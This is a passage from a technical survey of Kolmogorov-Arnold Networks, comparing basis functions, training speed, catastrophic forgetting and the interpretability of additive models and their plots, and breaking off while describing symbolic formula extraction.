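Ziyao Li's FastKAN uses Gaussians, which need one exponential instead of three passes. In Mysore's test on the H100, a FastKAN layer took 0.23 milliseconds, InKAN 0.25 and Efficient-KAN 0.72. *ABFR-KAN* (Ward and Imran, 2026) reports that FasterKAN, which uses another bell-shaped function, was about 1.5 times faster than FastKAN.

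On an evenly spaced grid, sums of Gaussians can closely approximate cubic B-splines. When Hoever and Schiele predicted house prices with both, the Gaussian version's error was only 1.4% higher. In Mysore's comparison, FastKAN was more accurate than Efficient-KAN on three image datasets, but its squared error was about ten times higher on sin(x₁ + x₂) and four times higher on a product of two inputs. The B-spline grids in those two tests did not cover all the data.

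Gaussians approximate B-splines poorly on uneven grids, and FastKAN cannot adapt its grid to the data, so it normalises the inputs to each layer by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This makes the plots harder to interpret, because each normalised value depends on all the layer's inputs and an edge's curve no longer shows the effect of one input alone. Hoever and Schiele's software can avoid this problem by stretching Gaussian grids to fit the data.

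The ReLU bump keeps exact local support, since it is zero outside the interval from s to e. It reaches 1 at the midpoint, and training can move both ends. ReLU-KAN took about one second on the [4, 4, 2, 1] network that took the original KAN 34 seconds on a GPU. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues also report errors one to three orders of magnitude lower. But the bump's second derivative jumps at s and e, while that of a cubic B-spline is continuous. This can matter when a network solves a differential equation containing second derivatives.

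Wavelets are short waves that can be stretched and shifted. A narrow wavelet can capture a sudden pulse and a wide one a slower change, so wavelets suit signals that contain both. But if every edge learns its own width a and centre b, the program can no longer compute the basis once per input and loses Efficient-KAN's main saving.

### Functions that act everywhere

Chebyshev polynomials are cheap to compute because each follows from the previous two:

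T₀(x) = 1, T₁(x) = x, T_{n+1}(x) = 2x·T_n(x) − T_{n−1}(x)

Chebyshev polynomials approximate smooth functions efficiently, which is consistent with the good results some Chebyshev KANs have had on differential equations. But every coefficient affects the whole curve, so correcting an error at one end can worsen the fit at the other. Shukla and colleagues also found that high polynomial degrees can make training unstable.

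Chebyshev polynomials are normally used between −1 and 1, so most Chebyshev KANs first pass their inputs through tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes all numbers into that range. Inputs of 3 and 4 become 0.995 and 0.999, which are so close that the network can hardly produce different outputs for them. The squeezing also makes the network harder to read, because the edge function x, which the multiplication network needs, is no longer one of the basis functions. A polynomial in tanh(x) can only approximate it over a limited range.

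Legendre and Jacobi polynomials have similar advantages and problems. In *SW-KAN*, Azarpour and Kazemi (2026) review a comparison of 18 polynomial families in which none was consistently best. They propose another family, defined for positive numbers, and convert each input x to exp(tanh(x)). Their network classified 98.24% of MNIST digits correctly, more than any of the 18. The conversion flattens for large inputs as tanh does, although they present it as a way to reduce saturation.

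Fourier functions suit periodic targets. A program can compute each wave from the previous one, for example with cos((n + 1)x) = cos(nx)·cos(x) − sin(nx)·sin(x), without calling a slow sine or cosine routine each time. However, the resulting curve must repeat every 2π, and it ripples near sudden jumps.

Sinc functions also ripple, but their coefficients are easy to interpret. Each function equals 1 at its own grid point and 0 at all the others, so its coefficient is the height of the curve at that point. In Noorizadegan and colleagues' summary of the literature, a sinc KAN fit functions more accurately than an MLP but took longer per training step.

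### Sharing functions between edges

A network can also save time by learning fewer functions. The grouped rational KAN, designed for transformers, uses ratios of polynomials:

F(x) = (a₀ + a₁x + … + a_m xᵐ) / (1 + |b₁x + … + b_n xⁿ|)

The denominator is never below 1, so the function stays finite at every finite input. All the inputs in a group share one such function, and an ordinary weight matrix then combines the results. This needs only slightly more arithmetic than an MLP. But the edges now carry differently scaled copies of a few shared curves instead of each having its own, which makes the network much like the ones with learnable activations that Liu and colleagues had found hard to read.

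PowerMLP goes further and puts fixed functions back on the nodes. Qiu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *PowerMLP*, add a SiLU term to each hidden layer of an MLP with ReLUᵏ activations. Their operation counts for three very small networks show how much the recursion costs:

| Network | Shape | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN, G = 3, k = 3 | [2, 1, 1] | 24 | 564 |
| MLP | [2, 6, 1] | 25 | 36 |
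| PowerMLP, k = 3 | [2, 4, 1] | 25 | 40 |

In the reported experiments, PowerMLP trained about 40 times faster than a KAN and was usually more accurate, though it did worse than an MLP on images. It keeps the KAN's expressive power but has no edge functions to plot, so it loses the KAN's main claim to readability.

### Equal arithmetic, unequal time

Operation counts can be a poor guide to speed. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026) compares versions of the feed-forward block, normally an MLP, which is the part of a language model's layer that processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. The Chebyshev version needs only about 0.7% more operations than the MLP because groups of inputs share cubic polynomials.

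On an Apple M4 Pro chip, the Chebyshev block was 9.2 times slower than the MLP block. Its two matrix multiplications took 2.0 milliseconds, about as long as the whole MLP block, but computing the polynomials took another 18.4 milliseconds. Most of that time went into rearranging data and running many small steps. Compiling the block, which automatically merges some of these steps, reduced the slowdown to 4.6 times. On an Nvidia RTX A6000, without compilation, the Chebyshev block was 5.5 times slower than the MLP and a grouped rational block was 4.5 times slower.

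Complete training runs on the Apple chip differed less. The model with MLP blocks took 562 seconds, the rational model 826, a B-spline KAN (G = 2) 1,085 and the Chebyshev model 1,246. The Chebyshev model took longer to train than the B-spline one, although it generated text about 10% faster.

The slowdown was even larger for grouped rational layers in image recognition. Raffel and Chen (*FlashKAT*, 2026) found that a transformer with these layers took 102 to 123 times as long per training step as a standard one of the same size. Making the rational functions do eight times as much arithmetic didn't change the time, because the GPU was spending nearly all of it waiting for memory.

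The delay arose when the program calculated how to adjust the coefficients. In one test, 155 million input values all contributed to just 80 shared coefficients, so the program had to add many contributions to the same places in memory, one at a time. FlashKAT first adds them up in batches in the chip's fast memory. This made training up to 86.5 times faster, but the model still processed 27–30% fewer images per second than a standard transformer.

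### Fused programs and custom chips

FlashKAT is one of several programs written to run KAN layers on GPUs. Others fuse the basis calculation with the matrix multiplication, so the GPU never stores the large intermediate array of basis values. For Gaussian layers, *Rethinking Vision Architectures with Gated Linear Attention and KAN* (2026) reports speedups of 1.4 to 1.7 times at a width of 128 and 17 to 44 times at a width of 4,096. *PolyKAN* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the calculation of Chebyshev polynomials with a lookup table, storing their values at many points and interpolating between them. Training was 1.4 to 12 times faster, with no loss of accuracy.

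These speedups are relative to slower KAN programs. Mysore didn't time an MLP, or the backward pass that training also needs. The 27–30% gap is the best direct comparison with a standard network here, and it comes from a design that shares its curves. *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that its layers ran about eight times slower than ordinary linear layers of the same shape on an H100, although they need only about twice as many operations. They held up to 220 times as many parameters, so the time per parameter was much lower. But each of their learned functions takes two inputs, so it is a surface instead of a curve.

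Custom hardware changes which basis is best. An edge function is fixed after training. An 8-bit input has only 256 possible values, so a table with 256 entries can replace the whole function, whatever its basis. Designers have built such tables into field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits users can configure. But *BiKA* (2026) points out that every edge function needs its own table, so the circuit grows with the network. The [784, 100, 10] digit classifier would need 79,400 tables.

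The local support of B-splines is an advantage during training, when the curves keep changing. The FPGA design in *Ultrafast On-Chip Online Learning via Spline Locality in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) looks up only the bumps that are nonzero at the current input and updates only their coefficients, four per edge for cubic splines, whereas a Chebyshev or Fourier edge would have to update all of its coefficients. Another prototype, in *Concurrent training methods for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2025), trains a two-layer network on a basic FPGA in 14 clock cycles per example. Wider layers take the same number of cycles as long as they fit on the chip.

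## Do spline networks avoid catastrophic forgetting?

Liu and colleagues claim that KANs resist catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on new ones, because training updates B-splines locally. These local updates also make B-splines efficient to train on a chip. Researchers measure forgetting by training a network on several tasks in turn, without going back to earlier data, and then testing it on all of them.

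A cubic edge function with G = 5 has eight coefficients, and training on one data point changes only four of them. A point in the first interval changes coefficients 1 to 4 and a point in the last changes 5 to 8, so these two can't interfere. But a point in the middle interval changes coefficients 3 to 6, so it can interfere with both. Two points share no coefficients only if at least three whole intervals lie between them, so locality gives very little protection against forgetting on a grid this coarse.

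The five-peaks demonstration used a much finer grid. Cacciatore, Morelli and colleagues (2024) repeated it in *A Preliminary Study on Continual Learning in Computer Vision Using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* with a single edge function and G = 200, which gives 203 coefficients. If the peaks divide the range equally, each has 40 intervals, and neighbouring peaks share only three coefficients. The KAN again kept the earlier peaks.

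However, some parameters of an edge function affect the whole curve. If training raises the SiLU factor w_b by 0.1, the curve moves by 0.064 at x = 0.9, even if all the new data lie near −0.9. The factor w_s rescales the entire spline. Cacciatore and colleagues tried every combination of training and freezing these two factors and the bias, a constant that the original software adds, and found that freezing all three worked best on the five peaks. Lee, Gomes and colleagues point out in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Still Catastrophically Forget but Differently from MLP* that updating the grid to fit recent data can also destroy what the network learned from older data.

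### Why locality weakens with more inputs

An earlier spline network had the same difficulty with many dimensions that Liu and colleagues mention. Van Deventer, Janse van Rensburg and Bosman (2022) made the same argument from locality in *KASAM*, two years before the KAN paper, and tested it on functions of two inputs.

In one experiment, the simplest model, which adds one spline for each input, was trained on a smooth function over the unit square. It was then trained to output zero in a small central square covering 1% of the area. This second round of training damaged what the model had learned across a cross-shaped region. Changing the first input's spline near 0.5 affects every point where that input is near 0.5, whatever the second input is, and the same is true of the second input's spline. With 32 basis functions per input, the cross can cover about half the unit square.

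Training on one example therefore avoids changing the coefficients used by another only if the two are far apart in every input. With G = 5, two values chosen at random from the range have an 8% chance of sharing no coefficients. For examples with two independent inputs the chance is 0.64%, and for images with 784 pixels it is practically zero. Real images of handwritten digits are even more likely than random images to share coefficients, because their corner pixels are nearly always black.

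Lee and colleagues call this problem "spline input overlap" and note that some overlap is desirable. A network that has learned to detect lines in one set of images can reuse that ability on another set only if the new images activate the same parts of its curves.

Hidden layers add another way to forget. When a new task changes the first layer, old inputs produce different hidden values and land on different parts of the later curves, so the output can be wrong even if those curves haven't changed. When van Deventer and colleagues stacked spline layers, they lost the guarantee they had for the additive model. After the second task, mean absolute error over the whole square was 0.33 for the additive model, 0.98 for the stacked model and 1.28 for an ordinary network. The stacked model also included some very coarse splines, which may account for part of its forgetting.

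### Two opposite results on handwritten digits

Yu and colleagues split MNIST into three tasks: the digits 0–2, then 3–5, then 6–9. They trained each network for one pass through each task's images and then tested it on all three. Two of their comparisons, with accuracy in per cent:

| Matched on | Network | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6–9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million parameters | KAN | 0 | 0 | 95.1 | 31.7 |
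| 0.4 million parameters | MLP | 74.5 | 64.6 | 87.7 | 75.6 |
| 3.7 million operations | KAN | 0 | 0 | 95.9 | 32.0 |
| 3.7 million operations | MLP | 50.5 | 55.0 | 95.4 | 67.0 |

The KANs scored zero on the first two tasks at every size tested. This is worse than guessing, and probably means they had learned to answer only with digits from the last task. At 3.7 million operations, the MLP learned the new digits about as well as the KAN and still recognised half of the old ones. The MLP also remembered more at equal parameters, but that may be because it had learned the new digits less thoroughly.

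Cacciatore and colleagues found conditions that suited KANs better. They split MNIST into five tasks of two digits each and gave every network about 914,000 parameters. For each network, they tried 200 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate decay and number of passes through the data. Efficient-KAN's best accuracy over all ten digits was 52%, compared with 40% for the MLP and 28% for the original KAN software.

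A slow learning rate explains much of the 52%. The best Efficient-KAN run used a rate of 0.00001, at least ten times lower than Yu and colleagues' rates, and reduced it by 20% at each new task. The network still recognized old digits partly because it learned little about new ones, and at its highest score it never predicted 8 or 9. The reported scores are also the highest reached at any point during the last task, and both KANs reached theirs near its start.

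The networks' shapes differed as well. Yu and colleagues' image KANs had at most 16 hidden nodes per layer, while Cacciatore and colleagues' KAN had 128 in its single hidden layer. Their MLP had three hidden layers, and deeper networks may forget more. Efficient-KAN did much better than the original software even though both had the same shape, grid size and cubic splines, so locality itself can't explain the difference.

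The settings that prevented forgetting on the five peaks did not work for the digit tasks. Neither KAN could learn those tasks with the scale factors frozen, so Cacciatore and colleagues had to let w_s change.

### When a finer grid helps

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Rahman, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on forgetting proportional to the overlap between the ranges in which two tasks activate an edge function. If there is no overlap, the bound is zero. But a full edge function also includes a SiLU term, weighted by w_b, that is nonzero everywhere except at x = 0, so it doesn't meet this condition unless w_b is zero.

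They also conclude that forgetting grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Their formula contains the factor r^(d_i + d_j), where r is the radius of the active range and d_i and d_j are the dimensions of the two tasks. When r is below 1, this factor shrinks as the dimensions rise, which is the opposite of their conclusion, so support for it has to come from experiments.

In one experiment, a small KAN learned to add 1 to other numbers, then 2, and so on up to 5. With binary numbers it forgot almost nothing, but this is weak evidence that the locality of splines prevents forgetting. The network processed one pair of bits at a time, together with a carry, so all five tasks followed the same rule. Its error on the later tasks had already fallen sharply while it was learning the first, so learning them required little change to what it had already learned.

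The network did forget with decimal numbers, but finer grids reduced the forgetting. After all five tasks, error on the first task had risen by 0.68 with G = 10 and by 0.57 with G = 20. Error on the fourth task, which had only one task after it, had risen by 0.25 with G = 10 and by 0.16 with G = 20.

In *KAN-CL*, Cheon (2026) found that a finer grid reduced forgetting on some tasks but not others. Each task in permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels differently, so the values at a given position change from task to task. Forgetting fell on these tasks as the grid size G rose to about 7–10. When the tasks were different digits with the pixels in their normal places, grid size made no difference, which Cheon attributes to the tasks' shared input ranges.

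Unprotected KANs and MLPs showed a similar pattern in Cheon's tests. The KAN forgot less on permuted digits, losing 57 percentage points of accuracy compared with the MLP's 72. It forgot more on split digits (37 points against 29) and slightly more on rotated ones (61 against 58).

A finer grid also leaves a KAN with fewer nodes at a fixed number of parameters, because each edge has more coefficients. Lee and colleagues found that wider KANs forgot less, because each training step left more of their parameters almost unchanged. They suggest that KANs can forget more than MLPs of the same size because the KANs are narrower.

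### Protecting what the network has learned

Lee and colleagues tested KANs on regression tasks, with and without standard methods against forgetting. One such method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which estimates how much each parameter mattered to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. The networks always knew which task they were working on. The scores below are R², averaged over the course of training, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the mean:

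| Tasks | MLP | KAN | MLP with EWC | KAN with EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 physics equations | 0.789 | 0.705 | 0.907 | 0.998 |
| Wind power, 8 periods | 0.651 | 0.629 | 0.680 | 0.709 |
| River levels and rainfall, 7 periods | 0.109 | 0.159 | 0.217 | 0.289 |

Without protection against forgetting, the KAN did worse than the MLP on the first two benchmarks. On the third it scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant and the KAN had almost six times as many parameters. With EWC, the KAN did better on all three, though the difference on the river data was again not significant. When Lee and colleagues trained the networks on all the tasks at once, KANs and MLPs were almost equally accurate, so the gaps in the table come from learning the tasks in sequence.

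The physics benchmark should have suited a KAN because each equation had its own inputs, and Lee and colleagues set the unused inputs to zero. But each input's spline also has coefficients that control its shape around zero, and later equations could still change them. All the equations also shared the hidden nodes.

Lee and colleagues also designed WiseKAN, which freezes the coefficients that earlier tasks need and leaves the rest for new ones. This prevents forgetting entirely but gradually uses up the network's capacity. WiseKAN beat an equivalent MLP on the physics and wind data but not on the river data. Lee and colleagues doubt that such modest gains justify the extra complexity.

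Cheon's method, KAN-CL, also works on individual coefficients. It scores each one by how strongly the old task's predictions depended on it and how much the old inputs activated its bump, then penalises changes in proportion to the score. On permuted digits, this reduced forgetting to 7 points, compared with 17 for an MLP with EWC. But the KAN had less to forget because it learned less in the first place, and its final accuracy was 52%, compared with 66% for the MLP. The MLP with EWC was also more accurate on split and rotated digits.

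Cheon also put a KAN classifier on top of a convolutional image network and trained it on ten groups of classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. EWC protected the convolutional part, and KAN-CL protected the classifier. Forgetting was 1 point, compared with 37 points with an MLP classifier. However, the MLP classifier was unprotected, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the splines from the effect of the penalty. With EWC on every part of the network, forgetting was only 3 points.

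Rahman and colleagues tried KANs as adapters, small trainable additions to a language model whose original weights stay fixed. They trained two Llama 2 models on five batches of facts, one after another, using EWC throughout. After the last batch, the KAN adapters retained more of the earlier facts than ordinary adapters in 9 of 16 comparisons at the smaller adapter size and 13 of 16 at the larger size. At the smaller size, the KAN adapters had about ten times as many parameters as the ordinary ones, and each batch contained at most five examples.

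### KAN classifiers on pretrained networks

Many recent methods for continual learning start with a large pretrained image network and train a few additional parameters and a linear classifier. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *KAC*, replaced the linear classifier with a B-spline KAN layer and found that this worsened forgetting. They argue that a single layer of splines fits high-dimensional features poorly, so training has to change the features more for each new task, which disrupts the old classes.

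*KAC* (2025) reports better results with four Gaussians per feature than with B-splines. One test used ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and otherwise unusual pictures in 200 classes. With the classes split into 40 tasks, using the new classifier in four existing methods raised final accuracy by 2 to 5 points. On 200 species of birds, also in 40 tasks, the gains were 12 to 27 points. The gains were much smaller with only five tasks, and the paper's supplement reports little change on CIFAR-100.

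The extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement. In a test with 20 tasks on ImageNet-R, the linear classifier reached 74.4%, the Gaussian one 77.9% and an MLP with about as many parameters 73.6%. Hu and colleagues credit locality, since each class can respond to its own range of each feature. But their Gaussians are wide, with centres 1.33 apart and a standard deviation of 1, so each still has 41% of its full height at its neighbour's centre. A typical example therefore changes most of a feature's four coefficients for a given class, whereas a data point in the five-peaks test changed four out of 203.

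## When does a plotted curve explain a model?

Tests of accuracy and forgetting treat a network as a whole, but the claim that people can read a KAN depends on the plots of its individual edge functions. Statisticians have worked with such plots since 1986, when Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced the generalized additive model (GAM):

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each f_i is a shape function, a curve that depends on one input. The link function g sets the scale of the prediction. When the outcome is a price, g usually leaves it unchanged. When the outcome is yes or no, g is the logarithm of the odds, because a sum can take any value while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

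If x₁ rises from 2 to 3, the right-hand side changes by f₁(3) − f₁(2), whatever the other inputs are. The plot of f₁ therefore shows everything the model does with x₁, and a reader can reproduce any prediction by taking a value from each plot and adding them up. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* stresses that these plots describe the calculation exactly, unlike explanations that only approximate a model. But the effect of a change in x₁ is independent of the other inputs only on the scale of the link. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability from 10% to 23%, or from 50% to 73%.

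The first GAMs used smooth splines. In 2012 Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and Johannes Gehrke built the shape functions from many small decision trees, each correcting some of the remaining error. A year later they and Giles Hooker added terms for pairs of inputs, f_ij(x_i, x_j), which a reader can view as heat maps. Twenty-two inputs form 231 pairs, so their method adds only the most useful ones. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used program of this type.

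### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could take antibiotics at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but they judged it unsafe and used logistic regression, a simpler model. They did so because another method had learned from the same data that patients with asthma had a lower risk. Caruana (2017) explains in his slides that the pattern was real. Doctors considered these patients to be at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, and people with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. A model that sent them home would have denied them the treatment that helped keep them alive.

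Caruana, Lou and colleagues later applied additive models to pneumonia risk in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. According to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the new model also gave patients with chest pain or heart disease a lower risk. The rule-learning program had missed both effects. The abstract adds that the neural network had probably learned them in the 1990s without anyone noticing. With an additive model, researchers can find the term behind such an effect and correct it.

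The plots showed what the model had learned, but they could not by themselves reveal that treatment was the cause. People with medical knowledge had to recognise the danger.

### Where the readability comes from

In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues replaced the trees with neural networks. Their neural additive model (NAM) gives each input its own small network, adds up the outputs and trains all the networks together. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) credits NAM with reviving additive models in deep learning.

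Nobody can read the weights inside a NAM, but each small network has only one input, so a plot of its output shows the whole function. NAMs are therefore a counterexample to Liu and colleagues' tentative conclusion that a readable network can't have separate weights. A GAM is readable because it only adds its curves, and it matters much less whether splines, trees or neural networks produce them.

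A KAN of shape [n, 1] is a GAM, since its output is a sum of n edge functions with one input each. *Explainable Functional Relation Discovery for Battery State-of-Health Using Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2026) uses a [2, 1] KAN to estimate how far a battery has aged, and distinguishes it from a GAM partly because its curves add a SiLU term to the splines. But a GAM's shape functions can have any form, so a network with this term can still be a GAM. The paper also mentions that KANs can be deeper than GAMs, which is a real difference but doesn't apply to a [2, 1] network, since it has no hidden layer.

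Erdmann and colleagues trained a [22, 1] KAN on their simulated collisions. It classified 81.5% of the validation data correctly, only about 1.5 points less than their deeper KANs. They expected its curves to resemble log-likelihood ratios, and they did. If the inputs are independent within each type of collision, probability theory gives

log-odds = constant + Σ log[p(x_i | one top quark) / p(x_i | top–antitop pair)]

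where each p is the probability of a value of x_i in that type of collision. This is an additive model, and a physicist can check each curve against histograms of the data. Some of the real inputs were strongly correlated, so the match was only approximate.

### One hidden node

A KAN of shape [n, 1, 1] passes an additive score through one more learned curve:

f(x) = Φ(φ₁(x₁) + … + φₙ(xₙ))

*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) points out that statisticians already knew this form as a GAM with an unknown link. A reader can still use each inner curve to see how its input changes the score. If the outer function Φ is increasing, anything that raises the score also raises the output, but by an amount that depends on the other inputs. In the [2, 1, 1] network for exp(sin(πx) + y²), moving x from 0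 to 0.5 always adds 1 to the score, but the output rises from 1 to 2.7 if y = 0 and from 2.7 to 7.4 if y = 1.

Networks with more hidden nodes sometimes end up in this form. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* (2025), a study of numbers that arise in the mathematics of symmetry, describes a KAN that in effect transforms each input, adds the results and applies one more curve. Liu and colleagues' knot network is also nearly additive.

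### A second hidden node

To multiply inputs that can be positive or negative, a KAN needs two hidden nodes. In the [2, 2, 1] multiplication network from the first section, these are h₁ = x + y and h₂ = x² + y², and the output is h₁²/2 − h₂/2. Suppose x rises from 0.3 to 0.4:

| y | Change in h₁²/2 | Change in −h₂/2 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.115 | −0.035 | +0.08 |
| 0.2 | +0.055 | −0.035 | +0.02 |
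| −0.2 | +0.015 | −0.035 | −0.02 |

In every row, the two edges leaving x add 0.1 to h₁ and 0.07 to h₂, yet the output rises in two rows and falls in the third. Both first-layer curves rise over this range, so someone who read them like shape functions would wrongly conclude that raising x always raises the output.

For any KAN with one hidden layer, the effect of a small change in x_i is

∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j Φ_j′(h_j)·φ_{j,i}′(x_i)

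where ′ means the slope of a curve. The slope of the first-layer curve depends only on x_i, but the slope of Φ_j depends on h_j, which mixes all the inputs. The curve for x_i therefore has no fixed meaning until the reader knows the values of the other inputs.

A network of any width is still additive if all its second-layer curves are straight, because their slopes are then constant. This is roughly what happened in *Forecasting VIX using interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2025), which predicts an index of expected stock-market volatility. Even with ten hidden nodes or an extra layer, the KANs learned mostly straight lines, and the model reduced to a weighted sum of its inputs.

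A reader can also sometimes be sure of the direction of an input's effect. If every Φ_j rises and every first-layer curve for x_i rises, the output must rise with x_i. In *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Seow (2026) derives conditions on the edge functions that guarantee an effect's direction. Investors in CAT bonds lose money if a natural disaster occurs, so the bonds' price should fall as disasters become more frequent.

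Adding a hidden layer can make the plots much less useful. Erdmann and colleagues found that the first-layer curves in their [22, 3, 1] KAN no longer matched those of the additive network. They found their [22, 45, 1] KAN, which had more than 1,000 curves, hard to interpret.

The curves of a KAN can't always be read separately, even if the network is called shallow. *LabelKAN* (Grimson, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses what it calls shallow KANs to improve predictions of where 200 bird species occur. Each species has its own [200, 8, 1] network, with 1,608 curves. The paper describes KANs as more interpretable than other neural networks, partly because users can plot the splines. But the influence of one species on another is spread over eight first-layer curves and depends on the other 199 inputs.

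### Plotting averages instead of edges

Users can also plot how the whole network responds to one input. A partial dependence plot varies that input and averages the predictions over the values of the others. *TabKAN* (2025), which applies KANs to tabular data, includes these plots alongside the edge functions. Partial dependence plots work for any model, including an MLP, so they don't support the claim that KANs are interpretable by construction. They can also hide interactions. For the product xy, with y spread evenly around zero, the partial dependence plot for x is flat.

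*GB–KAN* (Mohr and Frochte, 2026) adds up many small KANs and extracts a curve for each input by holding the others at reference values. For the function xy, the curve for x would rise with y held at 0.5 and fall with y held at −0.5. When the small KANs are purely additive, the reference values don't matter and the curves are exact. But the method also allows a ReLU after the first sum, and then the curves can miss interactions. The paper's accuracy tables don't include EBMs or NAMs, so they don't show whether KANs improve on existing additive models.

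Cheon, Joo and Lee do make this comparison. Their method, MJBoost, adds up many [n, 1, 1] KANs and splits the total exactly into curves for single inputs, surfaces for pairs and a remainder for larger groups. Across 35 prediction tasks, it had significantly lower error than EBM on 21 and higher error on two. The curves and surfaces typically accounted for 99.2% of the variation in its predictions.

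In a model of house prices around Seattle, increasing the above-ground area from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet adds $300,000 to the predicted price in the north of the county but $268,000 further south. The plotted surface for area and latitude shows this difference. But in a model of the noise from an aircraft wing section, leaving out the remainder, which plots of single inputs and pairs don't show, raised the error from 1.10 to 3.41 decibels. EBM, which uses only single inputs and pairs from the start, had an error of 1.55 decibels.

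These plots show averages over the whole model, not edge functions. The averaging treats the inputs as independent, so for the house prices it includes impossible combinations, such as a postcode paired with a latitude many miles away.

In *Interpretable Clinical Classification with Kolgomorov-Arnold Networks*, Almodóvar, Apellániz and colleagues (2025) compared an additive KAN with a nested one on medical data. They designed their plots for the additive KAN and wrote that the nested one would need new tools. The nested KAN classified body weight into seven levels with 98% accuracy, compared with 95% for the additive one. On heart disease, both ranked patients by risk about as well as logistic regression. The neural additive model (NAM) identified none of the patients with heart disease, which suggests that its training had gone wrong, so the study is poor evidence that splines beat neural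 networks as shape functions.

One additive formula for heart disease contains two terms for age (rescaled), 1.15·sin(0.79·Age + 0.6) and −1.09·sin(0.8·Age − 2.59). Despite their opposite signs, the terms are almost the same wave, and they add up to about 2.2·sin(0.8·Age + 0.6). This is easier to see in a plot than in the formula.

A readable curve is of little use if the model predicts badly. Almodóvar and colleagues plotted how insulin and other factors affect a model's predictions for hospital patients with diabetes. The model's area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking, was 0.53, and guessing would score 0.5. The curves describe the model correctly, but they give a doctor almost no information about patients.

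### Why additive curves can still mislead

An additive model can't represent interactions, and the resulting loss of accuracy varies widely between datasets. When Cheon, Joo and Lee removed all interactions from their method, the error rose by 2.7% in predicting the age of abalone (a shellfish) and by 248% in predicting wing noise.

Correlated inputs cause another problem. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, then x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 3x₁ − x₂ all make the same predictions, but the curve for x₂ rises in the first model, is flat in the second and falls in the third. Statisticians call the general problem concurvity. A combination of other inputs' curves can replace one input's curve, so effects can move between plots without changing the predictions.

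Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in which the outcome depended directly on three inputs, X₁, X₅ and X₆. X₅ was the square of X₃ plus a little noise. A NAM given the three correct inputs had an error of 0.528, and one given X₃ instead of X₅ had an error of 0.539. The difference is small enough that someone with real data could easily choose the wrong model and conclude that X₃ acts directly on the outcome.

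*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes a training penalty that discourages correlated shape functions. Zhang and colleagues found that the curves could still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. If two inputs are identical, the penalty also makes the model pick one arbitrarily.

The training method can also change what the plots show. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of GAM trained on records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. The models were about equally accurate, but two showed an effect of race and the third showed almost none. A model that uses few inputs can pick up the effect of race through correlated inputs, such as postcode, so its plot for race looks harmless.

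In intensive care data, Chang and colleagues found that the risk of death dropped sharply where a measure of how well patients absorb oxygen was exactly 332. Hospitals often don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. EBM's curve showed the drop, but a cubic spline smoothed it away and underestimated the risk for patients with nearby values. The edge functions of a standard KAN are also cubic splines, so an additive KAN with a coarse grid could hide the same error.

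Even a faithful curve may be hard to understand. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) points out that much work on GAMs assumes people can understand any one-variable function by plotting it, however complicated. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several models that predict about equally well, so that the experts can see which curves differ between models.

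## How is a formula read off a trained KAN, and where does this fail?

In a KAN with several hidden nodes, no single curve shows what an input does, but a formula would, because it states how the curves combine. To get a formula, Liu and colleagues shrink the network during training, replace each remaining curve with a named function such as a sine (a step they call symbolification), and have a computer algebra program write out the result.

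### Shrinking the network

Ordinary training minimises only the prediction error. Liu and colleagues add two penalties to it. The first is on the size of each edge function, defined as its average height, ignoring sign, over the N inputs that reach it:

|φ|₁ = (1/N)·Σ_s |φ(x_s)|

The size of a layer, |Φ|₁, is the sum of the sizes of its edge functions. The second penalty is on the layer's entropy:

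S(Φ) = −Σ p_{ij}·log p_{ij}, where p_{ij} = |φ_{ij}|₁ / |Φ|₁

Here p_{ij} is one edge's share of the layer's total size. Liu and colleagues found that the size penalty alone did not make KANs sparse enough. Suppose ten edges have a total size of 1. The size penalty is the same whether they share it equally or one edge has all of it, but the entropy is about 2.3 in the first case and 0 in the second. The entropy penalty therefore favours layers in which a few edges do most of the work. Training minimises

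prediction error + λ·Σ_l (|Φ_l|₁ + S(Φ_l))

where λ sets the strength of both penalties and is typically 0.01 or 0.001.

Pruning then removes whole nodes. The software finds the largest edge function entering each hidden node and the largest one leaving it, and deletes the node unless both have a size above 0.01.

### Naming the curves

A learned curve is often a shifted or stretched copy of a familiar function. For each candidate function f, the software therefore takes points on the curve and fits

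y ≈ c·f(ax + b) + d

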